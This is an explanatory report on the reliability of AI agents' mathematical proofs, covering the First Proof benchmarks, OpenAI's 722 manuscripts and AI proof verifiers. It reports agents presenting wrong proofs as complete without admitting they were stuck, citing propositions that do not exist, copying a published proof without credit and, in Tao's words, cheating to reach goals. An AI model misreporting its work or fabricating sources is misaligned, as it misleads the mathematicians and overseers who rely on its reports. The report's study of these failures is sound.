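# AI agents that do mathematics: how reliable they are, how far their reasoning can be understood, and how to supervise it

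## What does it mean to trust a proof written by an AI agent?

AI agents now prove theorems that professional mathematicians had left open. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that runs in a loop, so it can plan, use tools, call other models and revise its work before it answers. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results from a single internal model. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* noted that his proof takes up about 17 million lines of computer code, more than any human can digest. Mathematicians therefore have to ask why they should believe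 a proof that a machine wrote and that, in some cases, nobody has read. The answer depends on what they want to be sure of.

### Proofs and answers

Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) defines a proof as a rigorous, logical argument for whether a statement is true or false. A proof starts from facts the reader already accepts and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from what came before. Speaking on Science Friday, the mathematician Emily Riehl contrasted school problems, which have a numerical answer, with undergraduate contests, where competitors write proofs. A marker can check a number against an answer key, but a person or a program has to go through the argument of a proof, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common.

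One invalid step is enough to ruin a proof. For example, suppose a and b are equal and not zero. Multiplying both sides of a = b by a gives a² = ab. Subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factors into (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a equals b, this means 2b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1. Every step is valid except cancelling a − b, which is zero, and division by zero is undefined. The error also leads to other false results. If 2 = 1, then 1 = 0, and multiplying both sides by any number "proves" that the number is zero.

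An invalid argument is harder to notice when its conclusion is true than when it is absurd. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s and writes 1/4. The answer is right but the argument is invalid, because only common factors can be cancelled, and these 6s are digits. (The valid route is to divide top and bottom by 16.) The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the true value is 1/2. Leaving aside trivial cases like 11/11, there are 720 fractions made of two-digit numbers without zeros in which the last digit on top equals the first digit underneath. The trick works for exactly four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A teacher who happens to set those four and checks only the answers will give full marks to a method that fails on the other 716.

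Language models show the same mismatch. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges with a background in Olympiad mathematics grade more than 5,000 proofs by models from mid-2025. On problems with a checkable final answer, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8% when the proof also had to be correct, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%. Some slightly older results are much worse. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 Olympiad-level problems in which only 12.5% of the correct final answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, but the weakness comes from marking only the final answer, so a better model does not remove it.

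### Informal and formal proofs

Nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. They use ordinary mathematical prose and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. Such a proof is accepted when other mathematicians have gone through it and found it convincing, which is why Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* calls proof a social construct. The process works well but not perfectly. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's last theorem and presented his proof to applause in Cambridge in 1993, but a reviewer then found a significant flaw that took him another year to repair.

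A formal proof is written in a computer language, with every step spelled out so that a program can check the whole proof. Most recent AI mathematics uses Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking such proofs. Lean does not accept a step just because it looks plausible, as a tired reader might. But it checks only what the author wrote down. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues point out in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, the check does not by itself establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new. Agents produce both formal and informal proofs, often for the same theorem.

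### One run, from prompt to paper

A run that Anthropic described in August 2026, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, shows how such a proof comes about. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the points where its value is 0) control how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Before the hypothesis was proved, mathematicians measured progress by the share of zeros they could show to lie on that line. The record was about 41.6%.

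Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. The model ran inside Claude Code, which served as its harness, the program that controls which requests a model receives, in what order, and which of its output is kept. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and from then on mostly sent messages like "keep going". Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which are other instances of the model with their own tasks. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the function. Such checks can show that a claim is false but can't prove it true, because they cover only zeros that have already been computed.

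Claude proved a related result, that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. Subagents then reviewed the argument, searched for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result, and proved it again from scratch. Claude wrote the paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and Furman (2026) state in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* that Claude discovered and wrote the argument, and that they verified it and take responsibility for it. A Lean version accompanies the paper.

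Other systems arrange the same components differently. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how Google's Aletheia repeats a cycle of generating, verifying and correcting. The arrangement can matter as much as the model. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for one problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas, an open-source harness with a generate-and-verify loop, gave a correct one in 44 minutes.

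Most runs also involve selecting from several attempts. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares the usual method, "best-of-n", to several students who work separately and then hand in only the best solution. In the open-source system of *QED* (2026), the verifier accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs. People sometimes make the selection instead. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a public test with ten unpublished questions from their own research, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that for some problems its staff picked the best of a few attempts. The staff at first believed their proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed their minds after outside experts examined it. Selection makes the final proof more likely to be right, but it also favours whatever convinces the judge, so the wrong proofs that get through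 will tend to be convincing.

After an AI agent finds a proof, writing it up may produce several texts for the same theorem. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, people prepared the manuscripts together with the model that had found the arguments. The model then produced a Lean version of each, and OpenAI separately released a model's narration of its thinking process. A reader would use the Lean version to check whether a theorem is true, the manuscript to understand why it is true, and the narration to learn how the model arrived at it.

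### Three separate properties

Three properties of an AI agent's proof are easy to confuse. The proof is correct if every step follows logically. It is legible if a reader can understand and check it. The written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its result.

An argument can be legible without being both correct and faithful to how its author got the answer. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, and writes "cancel the sixes". Her argument is legible and faithful, but wrong. A classmate types 16 ÷ 64 into a calculator, sees 0.25, and then writes "divide top and bottom by 16". This argument is legible and correct, though it is not how she got the answer. That doesn't make it a worse proof, but a teacher learns little from it about how she will do on the next problem without the calculator.

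Claude's proof about the zeros of the zeta function is correct but hard to follow. It builds a matrix, a square table of numbers with about as many rows as there are zeros in the range under study, computes two totals from it, and uses an inequality about matrices to deduce how many zeros must lie on the critical line. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, calls the proof technically intricate and its main mechanism "not immediately transparent". He replaced the matrices with a single inequality and then applied a known theorem about the spacing of the zeros. This more transparent argument let him prove the same bounds and two more that are not in Claude's paper. One is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are either on the critical line or simple, meaning that they do not repeat.

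Mathematicians disagree about how valuable a correct proof is if nobody understands it. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London is less concerned. He told Live Science that there are already papers with 20 authors in which each understands one part and nobody understands the whole. But in those papers somebody understands every part, while an agent's proof may have parts that nobody understands.

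An incorrect proof can still be useful if a person can follow it well enough to find the errors. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether a widely used optimization method always settles on an answer. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts that the model kept giving him incorrect proofs. He could see where each one went wrong, so he kept the correct parts and fed them back in. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result.

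Ravi Vakil of Stanford had the opposite experience. A system built on Gemini produced a proof that he and his colleagues could follow line by line, and its clarity gave them a new idea for the general case, but Vakil could not say whether that idea came from them or from the model. Even a clear proof does not show where its ideas came from. Human authors can explain this by describing their false starts, whereas Tao considers current AI tools quite opaque about how they solve problems.

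### What rests on a proof

Mathematicians build on one another's theorems, so an error in one proof can carry over into later results. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* points out that many results hold only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. For decades, mathematicians stated that assumption openly in their proofs, but readers get no such warning when a theorem rests on an unnoticed mistake.

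Finding the mistakes takes expert time, which is scarce. Harvard FAS reports that the organizers of First Proof found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet for correctness. According to Tao, databases of open problems contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to check the work. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to judge them.

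Bad mathematicians used to be bad mathematical writers too, as a rule, and emphasized the wrong things, so an editor could often set a hopeless manuscript aside after a page. "AI has broken that signal," Tao told Live Science. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports that when models got stuck in First Proof, they produced long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance, without indicating that they were stuck. The Decoder reported Tao's remark that AI errors are often subtle but, once found, turn out to be stupid ones that no human would make. Polish also misleads readers when the proof is right, because AI prose often dwells on trivial steps and passes quickly over new ones. Human authors tend to slow down where they struggled, with an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and Tao argues that these signs of difficulty show readers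 where to pay attention.

Trust in AI proofs also matters outside mathematics, because people increasingly give AI systems work that they cannot easily check. They need methods of supervision that still work when the supervisor knows less than the system. Such methods are hard to test on legal advice or policy analysis, where experts may never agree on the right output. In mathematics, a proof is either correct or not, so a researcher can have an AI verifier (a language model that judges informal proofs) judge a thousand proofs and then count how many wrong ones it accepted. Supervision is difficult in mathematics too, because agents given a goal will, as Tao told Live Science, "cheat like crazy" to reach it. But only correctness can be checked this way. Whether a proof is legible depends on the reader, and whether a chain of thought is faithful depends on events inside the network, which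 an answer key does not record.

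## How often are the agents' proofs correct, and how do they fail?

In October 2026 the best publicly available agent solved nine out of ten unpublished research problems. In February the public models of the time solved two out of ten on an earlier set. Both results come from First Proof, which has now run three times. Since June its organizers have published every AI proof with the referees' reports, which makes it the best record of how agents fail. Most other figures about AI mathematics include only successes.

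### The February pilot

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) shared a first batch of ten questions and kept the answers encrypted. Each question had a human proof of no more than five pages. Anyone could work on the questions for a week, with any system, before the organizers released their solutions. The rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI, but the organizers did not enforce this. Mathematicians discussed the entries on a message board, but nobody graded them formally.

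The organizers also tried the leading public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but expert reviewers found only two correct. To help specialists judge such proofs, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) discussed the best ones alongside their own solutions in *First Proof Solutions and Comments*.

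OpenAI did better with an internal model that was still in training, but its result doesn't measure what any one model could do alone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at one point counted six proofs as very likely correct, but OpenAI later gave up its proof of problem 2, which left five. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT. The model also changed along the way. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved at least three more. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organizers could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done in other entries either.

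### The June benchmark

For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and an outside expert refereed each human proof. The contributors then tried their problems on several strong public models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of them solved any of the ten problems in the final set. Each competing system had to be a public model, or a harness that called public models and whose code First Proof could publish. It had 24 hours to work on the ten problems without human input.

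Thirty specialists graded the submissions, with two or three reading each one. They saw a random animal name instead of the system's name. They could rate a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions (a few easily corrected errors) or major revisions (a flaw that would take significant work to fix), or reject it. The organizers told referees who were unsure between minor and major revisions to choose minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to make the fix without anyone checking it. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or references.

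The organizers count the top two grades as a pass. One submission is missing because OpenAI server errors kept ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, from producing anything for problem 6. The other 39 received the following verdicts.

| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
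| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All | | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, or 44%. Momus accounts for nine of the 22 rejections, and its team reported that timeouts had corrupted the run. Without Momus, 16 of 29 passed, or 55%. A proof that passed may still contain small errors, because the "minor revisions" grade counts as a pass.

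The harnesses cost far more than the model inside them. UCLA's harness passed on five problems, as many as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed on six at 27 times the cost. It also spent more on harder problems. It passed on all four problems where it spent least, between $36 and $86 each, but on only one of the four where it spent most, which cost $2,657 in total. It spent $951 on Problem 4, from metric geometry, and produced only a partial solution. None of the four systems made substantial progress on that problem.

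At their best, the agents found new arguments. Problem 5 asks whether a certain equation for heat flow with random noise has at most one long-run equilibrium. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem took four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil proved a slightly stronger intermediate result by a different route, for $313, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

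The agents did best when a problem resembled published work. Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently published, and three of the four systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil's version followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels on the diagrams, without citing it. The organizers remark that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. The proof still passed because the mathematics was correct.

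### The October benchmark

The June rules did not discourage systems from submitting proofs that were probably wrong, so the organizers introduced negative marks for the third batch to encourage systems to give no answer instead of an incorrect one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the resulting scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. The scores run from −1 to 1, and 0.5 counts as correct.

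Suppose, to simplify the scale, that a correct proof scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −1 and a blank scores 0. If an agent's proof has probability p of being correct, the expected score from submitting it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is positive only if p is above one half, so the agent should submit nothing when its proof is more likely wrong than right. Choosing to submit nothing for lack of confidence is called abstention. Without the penalty, the expected score would be p, so submitting a proof would never be worse on average than leaving a blank.

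The problems in this batch had human proofs of up to 12 pages. As First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains, referees again worked without knowing which system had written what, and they scored correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately. The results on correctness were:

- ProofCouncil, now running mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems.
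- GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven.
- MerLean, an academic harness that runs on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved four.
- Siege, a harness from Anthropic that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and submitted nothing for five.
- Humanize, a harness around Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, solved none.

Siege was the only system to abstain on any problems, and two of the five proofs it did submit were still wrong. On the simplified scale above, it would earn 1 point. MerLean solved more problems, with four correct proofs to Siege's three, but would earn −2 because its other six proofs were wrong.

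Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can run, inspect or modify it. First Proof (2026) reports that all of Kimi K3's submissions contained major errors, at a total cost of about $2,000, and that reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. In this test, mathematicians who wanted a model they could inspect or modify would have had to give up almost everything the closed systems can do.

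GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, compared with $117 for its predecessor's in June. ProofCouncil produced two more correct proofs than GPT-6 Astra but cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. A harness can also do worse than its model alone. MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did on its own, though with ten problems some of that difference may be luck.

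Writing and attribution improved less than correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. In June they had flagged a missing or wrong reference in six of ProofCouncil's nine. ProofCouncil was right nine times out of ten, but a third of its October answers still received a negative average score for exposition.

### Why the batches do not combine

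In June and October, all the systems in a batch faced the same problems and the same kind of anonymous review, so they can fairly be compared with each other. The results of the three batches cannot be combined into one success rate, because almost everything else changed between them. The permitted length of the human proof rose from five pages to eight to twelve. In February nobody verified how much people had helped, whereas in the later batches the organizers ran the systems themselves, without human input. In June the editors decided which proofs passed, while in October passing depended on a score on a scale with penalties. The June problems had also been tested on strong models from April, so the June score measures how agents do on problems that ordinary queries had failed to solve.

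The size of the improvement since June is uncertain. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. But the June verdicts give ProofCouncil six passes, so its gain is two only if it gets credit for problem 6, which the organizers thought it could plausibly have solved if the servers had worked. Ten problems are also a small sample. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 40% to 89% for its true success rate on such problems.

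Other groups now report their own scores on the published First Proof problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues record a pass for their harness, Ansatz, on all ten June problems, including the one on which no official entrant made progress. Nine of the passes are based on an AI verifier's verdict and the tenth on a partial result. They state that these outcomes differ from expert validation and include continued searches. Their score is therefore not comparable with ProofCouncil's six.

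### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures scattered over many sources, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online index of them. At the end of October 2025, it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them with the status "open".

Earlier that month Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, had announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site "open" means only that he personally knows of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. OpenAI's later account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), lists the ten problems as having previously published solutions,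 along with ten others for which the model had found partial progress in the literature. Finding such results is useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved, but it is a different achievement from proving something new.

In a study from early 2026, Google DeepMind researchers ran Gemini on 700 problems listed as "open" in Bloom's index. According to a survey by Jiang and colleagues, an AI system screened the answers in ordinary language, and human experts then evaluated them. The researchers classified 13 problems (1.9%) as addressed. Eight of the 13 answers were solutions that already existed in the literature. The other five, or 0.7% of the 700 problems, seemed to be new solutions that the AI had found on its own.

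Even experts can miss an earlier solution. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and another AI system wrote formal versions of the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that one of the problems, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A formal proof cannot reveal whether a problem has already been solved. Number 728 was open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

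The 0.7% is for agents of early 2026, and the best agents now do far better. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September an OpenAI system settled a formulation of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a 166-page proof. The Erdős study is still informative about the steps between a raw answer and a new theorem, because a better model does not make it easier to know what the literature already contains.

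### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest set of AI proofs so far is the 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. A family can include a principal result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

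Corrections began within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which draws on a report by Retraction Watch, adds that the company revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and fix an outdated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in November a checking tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions still held after revision.

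About 42% of the main results came with a Lean version. For the rest, readers depend on the prose proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Few people can find them. Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own area, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

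The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first days are 2.4% of the release. In the June benchmark, 56% of the submissions failed. The October model was much stronger, but the two percentages also measure different things. The June referees read every submission, whereas OpenAI chose which October results to publish. A manuscript in the release also counts as faulty only once somebody has found the fault, so 2.4% is a minimum for the share of faulty manuscripts.

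### What a list of successes leaves out

Readers can't work out a success rate from a list of proved theorems unless they also know how many problems the agent tried. For the October release, the model's success rate was about 9% of the 4,000 problems, if each of the 372 families settled one problem. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well, and says that this is how open science works. OpenAI's August release of ten theorems didn't include the number of problems tried. The company estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison (2026)) that the company did not say how many other problems the model had spent money on without solving them.

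*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this selection problem by testing models on conjectures sampled at random from recent mathematics papers, so neither a company nor a model can choose the ones that suit it. Public logs do not solve the problem, because they can include many kinds of work. Jiang and colleagues contrast First Proof, which has a fixed set of problems and released referee reports, with the community wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, which records very mixed activity.

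An agent's chance of success also depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose it has a 20% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A company could then truthfully report that its agent proved the theorem, but a mathematician who runs the same agent once will probably get a wrong proof. The extra attempts also help only if someone can identify the correct proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a large swarm of agents and reportedly took millions of dollars' worth of computing, so it doesn't show how reliable a single query would be.

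The calculation is also too optimistic, because attempts by similar models are not independent. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compared the earlier results that proofs rely on, and found that proofs from different AI runs resemble one another nearly twice as much as they resemble human proofs. The pattern held across different models. Runs that use the same earlier results can also make the same mistake, as two of the systems did in June on problem 3.

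### How the proofs go wrong

Problem 3 starts with a set of weights that add up to 1. Each weight is switched on independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights are, the total weight switched on is at least p with probability at least p.

Part of the answer is easy. If p is between 1/2 and 1, two weights of 1/2 reach a total of p only when both are on, which has probability p², less than p. If p is 0.4, three weights of 1/3 reach it only when at least two are on, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, again less than p. The same three weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. Apart from 1/2 and 1, this leaves the range from 0 to 1/3, which is very hard to settle. The mathematicians who posed the problem had a proof only for values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that the whole range may be about as hard to settle as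 a conjecture that has not been fully proved in almost 40 years.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which both run on GPT-5.5 Pro, claimed to prove the inequality for the whole range and made essentially the same mistake. Each reduced the hard part to two lemmas (intermediate results) and attributed them to earlier papers, but the referees could not find either lemma there. The referees constructed a counterexample to the first lemma in UCLA's version. For ChatGPT's version, they pointed out that even a weakened form of the first lemma would amount to another open conjecture. ProofCouncil, which also runs mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, claimed less and passed. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is a whole number, and for a further family of values that appears to be new.

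Some proofs cite papers that do not contain the claims attributed to them. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was practically the problem itself and deduced the result from it in a few trivial steps. It attributed the theorem to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Larry Guth of MIT, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such proposition. The steps after the quotation were valid, so a reader who checked only the logic would have found nothing wrong. On problem 10, Momus made up a definition of the property it was supposed to establish, and supported the definition with a paper written before anyone had defined the property in that setting.

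**Hard steps presented as routine.** The June referees complained repeatedly that the agents dwelt on routine steps and hurried past difficult ones. One proof by the UCLA harness included a justification that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Problem 8 concerns matroids, which generalize the idea of independence among vectors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer was clear and readable, but it spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, which said the claim followed by standard arguments. Standard arguments are not sufficient there, and the well-known works it cited are not relevant to the claim.

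ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem had a gap that was harder to judge. It treated a key claim as known and cited two references, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true. They spent a lot of time working out how one might prove it, and debated whether the answer deserved major revisions or rejection. The editors rejected it. Gaps like this take reviewers a long time to assess because there is no false statement to point to.

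A proof can fail because it slightly changes the precise condition under which a theorem holds. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 5 relied on a theorem whose conclusion holds "almost everywhere", meaning that it may fail on a set of points with total probability zero, but the answer used the theorem as if the conclusion held everywhere. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 1/2, so the statement "the number is not 1/2" holds almost everywhere but is false at 1/2. In problem 5, the exceptional points were the whole difficulty. The answer even named the stronger property as its key point, but justified it with the misquoted theorem. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error.

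Some attempts addressed a different question from the one posed. Problem 1 asks whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. One does, but Momus tried to prove that none does, and it spent most of its effort on a hypothesis it did not need. On problem 4, the UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one posed, and the weaker theorem follows from standard facts.

Some of the rejected answers stated their limits. ProofCouncil's work on problem 4 went beyond the existing literature but made clear that it did not reach the main result, and the UCLA answer to problem 5 acknowledged its gap. The editors' summaries mention no such admission in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's four rejected answers, one of which claimed a complete and unconditional proof. The prompt may have contributed, since OpenAI had supplied one that told the model not to return "until a complete proof is achieved".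 An instruction that rules out a partial answer leaves the model no honest way to report that it is stuck. According to the commentator thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the prompt for the October release similarly told the model that it was meant to present a full solution even if a problem was open. First Proof did not test the same model with a less demanding prompt, so this explanation is a guess.

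**Errors inherited from another proof.** The October sign error was in one manuscript, and two others used a construction from that manuscript. A sign error can be as small as dividing both sides of −3x < 6 by −3 and writing x < −2 instead of x > −2. A referee who reads only a later paper and trusts the faulty one it relies on finds nothing wrong. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised an error had spread across several manuscripts, and that he thought OpenAI should have first announced the results that had Lean proofs. The withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Many of the 722 manuscripts derive their results from others in the same family, so a mistake in a principal result can invalidate several papers at once.

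## Can another AI model check a proof written in ordinary language?

Agents produce proofs faster than experts can read them, so developers and mathematicians often have a second language model check a proof first. This AI verifier can read proofs in any field of mathematics, and the proofs don't have to be translated into a formal language. Verifiers find many errors, including some that expert readers missed, but they also accept many wrong proofs. How likely an accepted proof is to be right depends on the verifier and on what share of the proofs it checked were right.

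### What a verifier receives and returns

Every verifier receives the problem and the proof. If somebody has already solved the problem, the verifier can also receive a reference solution (a proof that experts know to be right) and a marking scheme, which sets out how many points each part of the argument earns. Neither exists for an open problem, so the verifier has to judge the argument without them.

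Most verifiers return a verdict, correct or incorrect. Some return a score, such as the 0 to 7 scale used in a mathematical olympiad, and some name the first step that fails. For the false proof that 2 = 1, the right verdict is "incorrect" and the first wrong step is cancelling a − b.

Naming the first wrong step in a proof is harder than judging whether the proof is correct. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged olympiad-style proofs written by an older model, GPT-4o. Its verdict was right for 88.3% of the proofs, but only 72.3% when it also had to name the first wrong step. For the 16% that make up the difference, it correctly rejected the proof but named the wrong step, which would lead an author to repair a sound part of the argument.

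### From a verdict to a probability

Two rates measure a verifier's accuracy. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct proofs that it accepts. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of incorrect proofs that it accepts. A reader who sees the verdict "correct" wants to know the chance that the proof is right, which depends on t, f, and p, the share of correct proofs among all those the verifier was asked to judge.

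Suppose there are N proofs. Of these, pN are right, and the verifier accepts ptN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and the verifier accepts (1 − p)fN of those. The chance that an accepted proof is right is the number of right proofs accepted, divided by the number of all proofs accepted:

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 proofs are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 180 right proofs and 80 wrong ones, so about 31% of the proofs it accepts are wrong, even though it misjudges only 10% of all proofs.

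The checker's rejections are much more reliable than its acceptances. Of the 740 proofs it rejects, 720 (97%) are wrong. This is because most of the proofs were wrong to start with. If only 2% of the proofs were right, as may happen when an agent tries hundreds of hard problems, only about 16% of accepted proofs would be right.

Lowering the false acceptance rate makes acceptances more reliable by far more than raising the true acceptance rate does. If the verifier in the example accepted every right proof, its acceptances would be right 71% of the time instead of 69%. If it instead accepted only 1% of wrong proofs, its acceptances would be right 96% of the time. A single accuracy figure does not separate the two kinds of error. For example, a program that rejected everything would be 80% accurate on these 1,000 proofs but useless, because it would never identify a right one.

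### How many wrong proofs the verifiers accept

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of these rates on university mathematics. It contains 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, and five models wrote proofs for them. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more counts as a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs, following a marking scheme the experts had refined.

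The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table gives the results for three of the seven AI graders. The last column comes from applying the reasoning above to the other two columns.

| AI grader | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 73% |

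A proof picked at random had a 68% chance of being correct. Llama's approval raised that to only 73%. The other two graders did better but still accepted more than a third of the wrong proofs.

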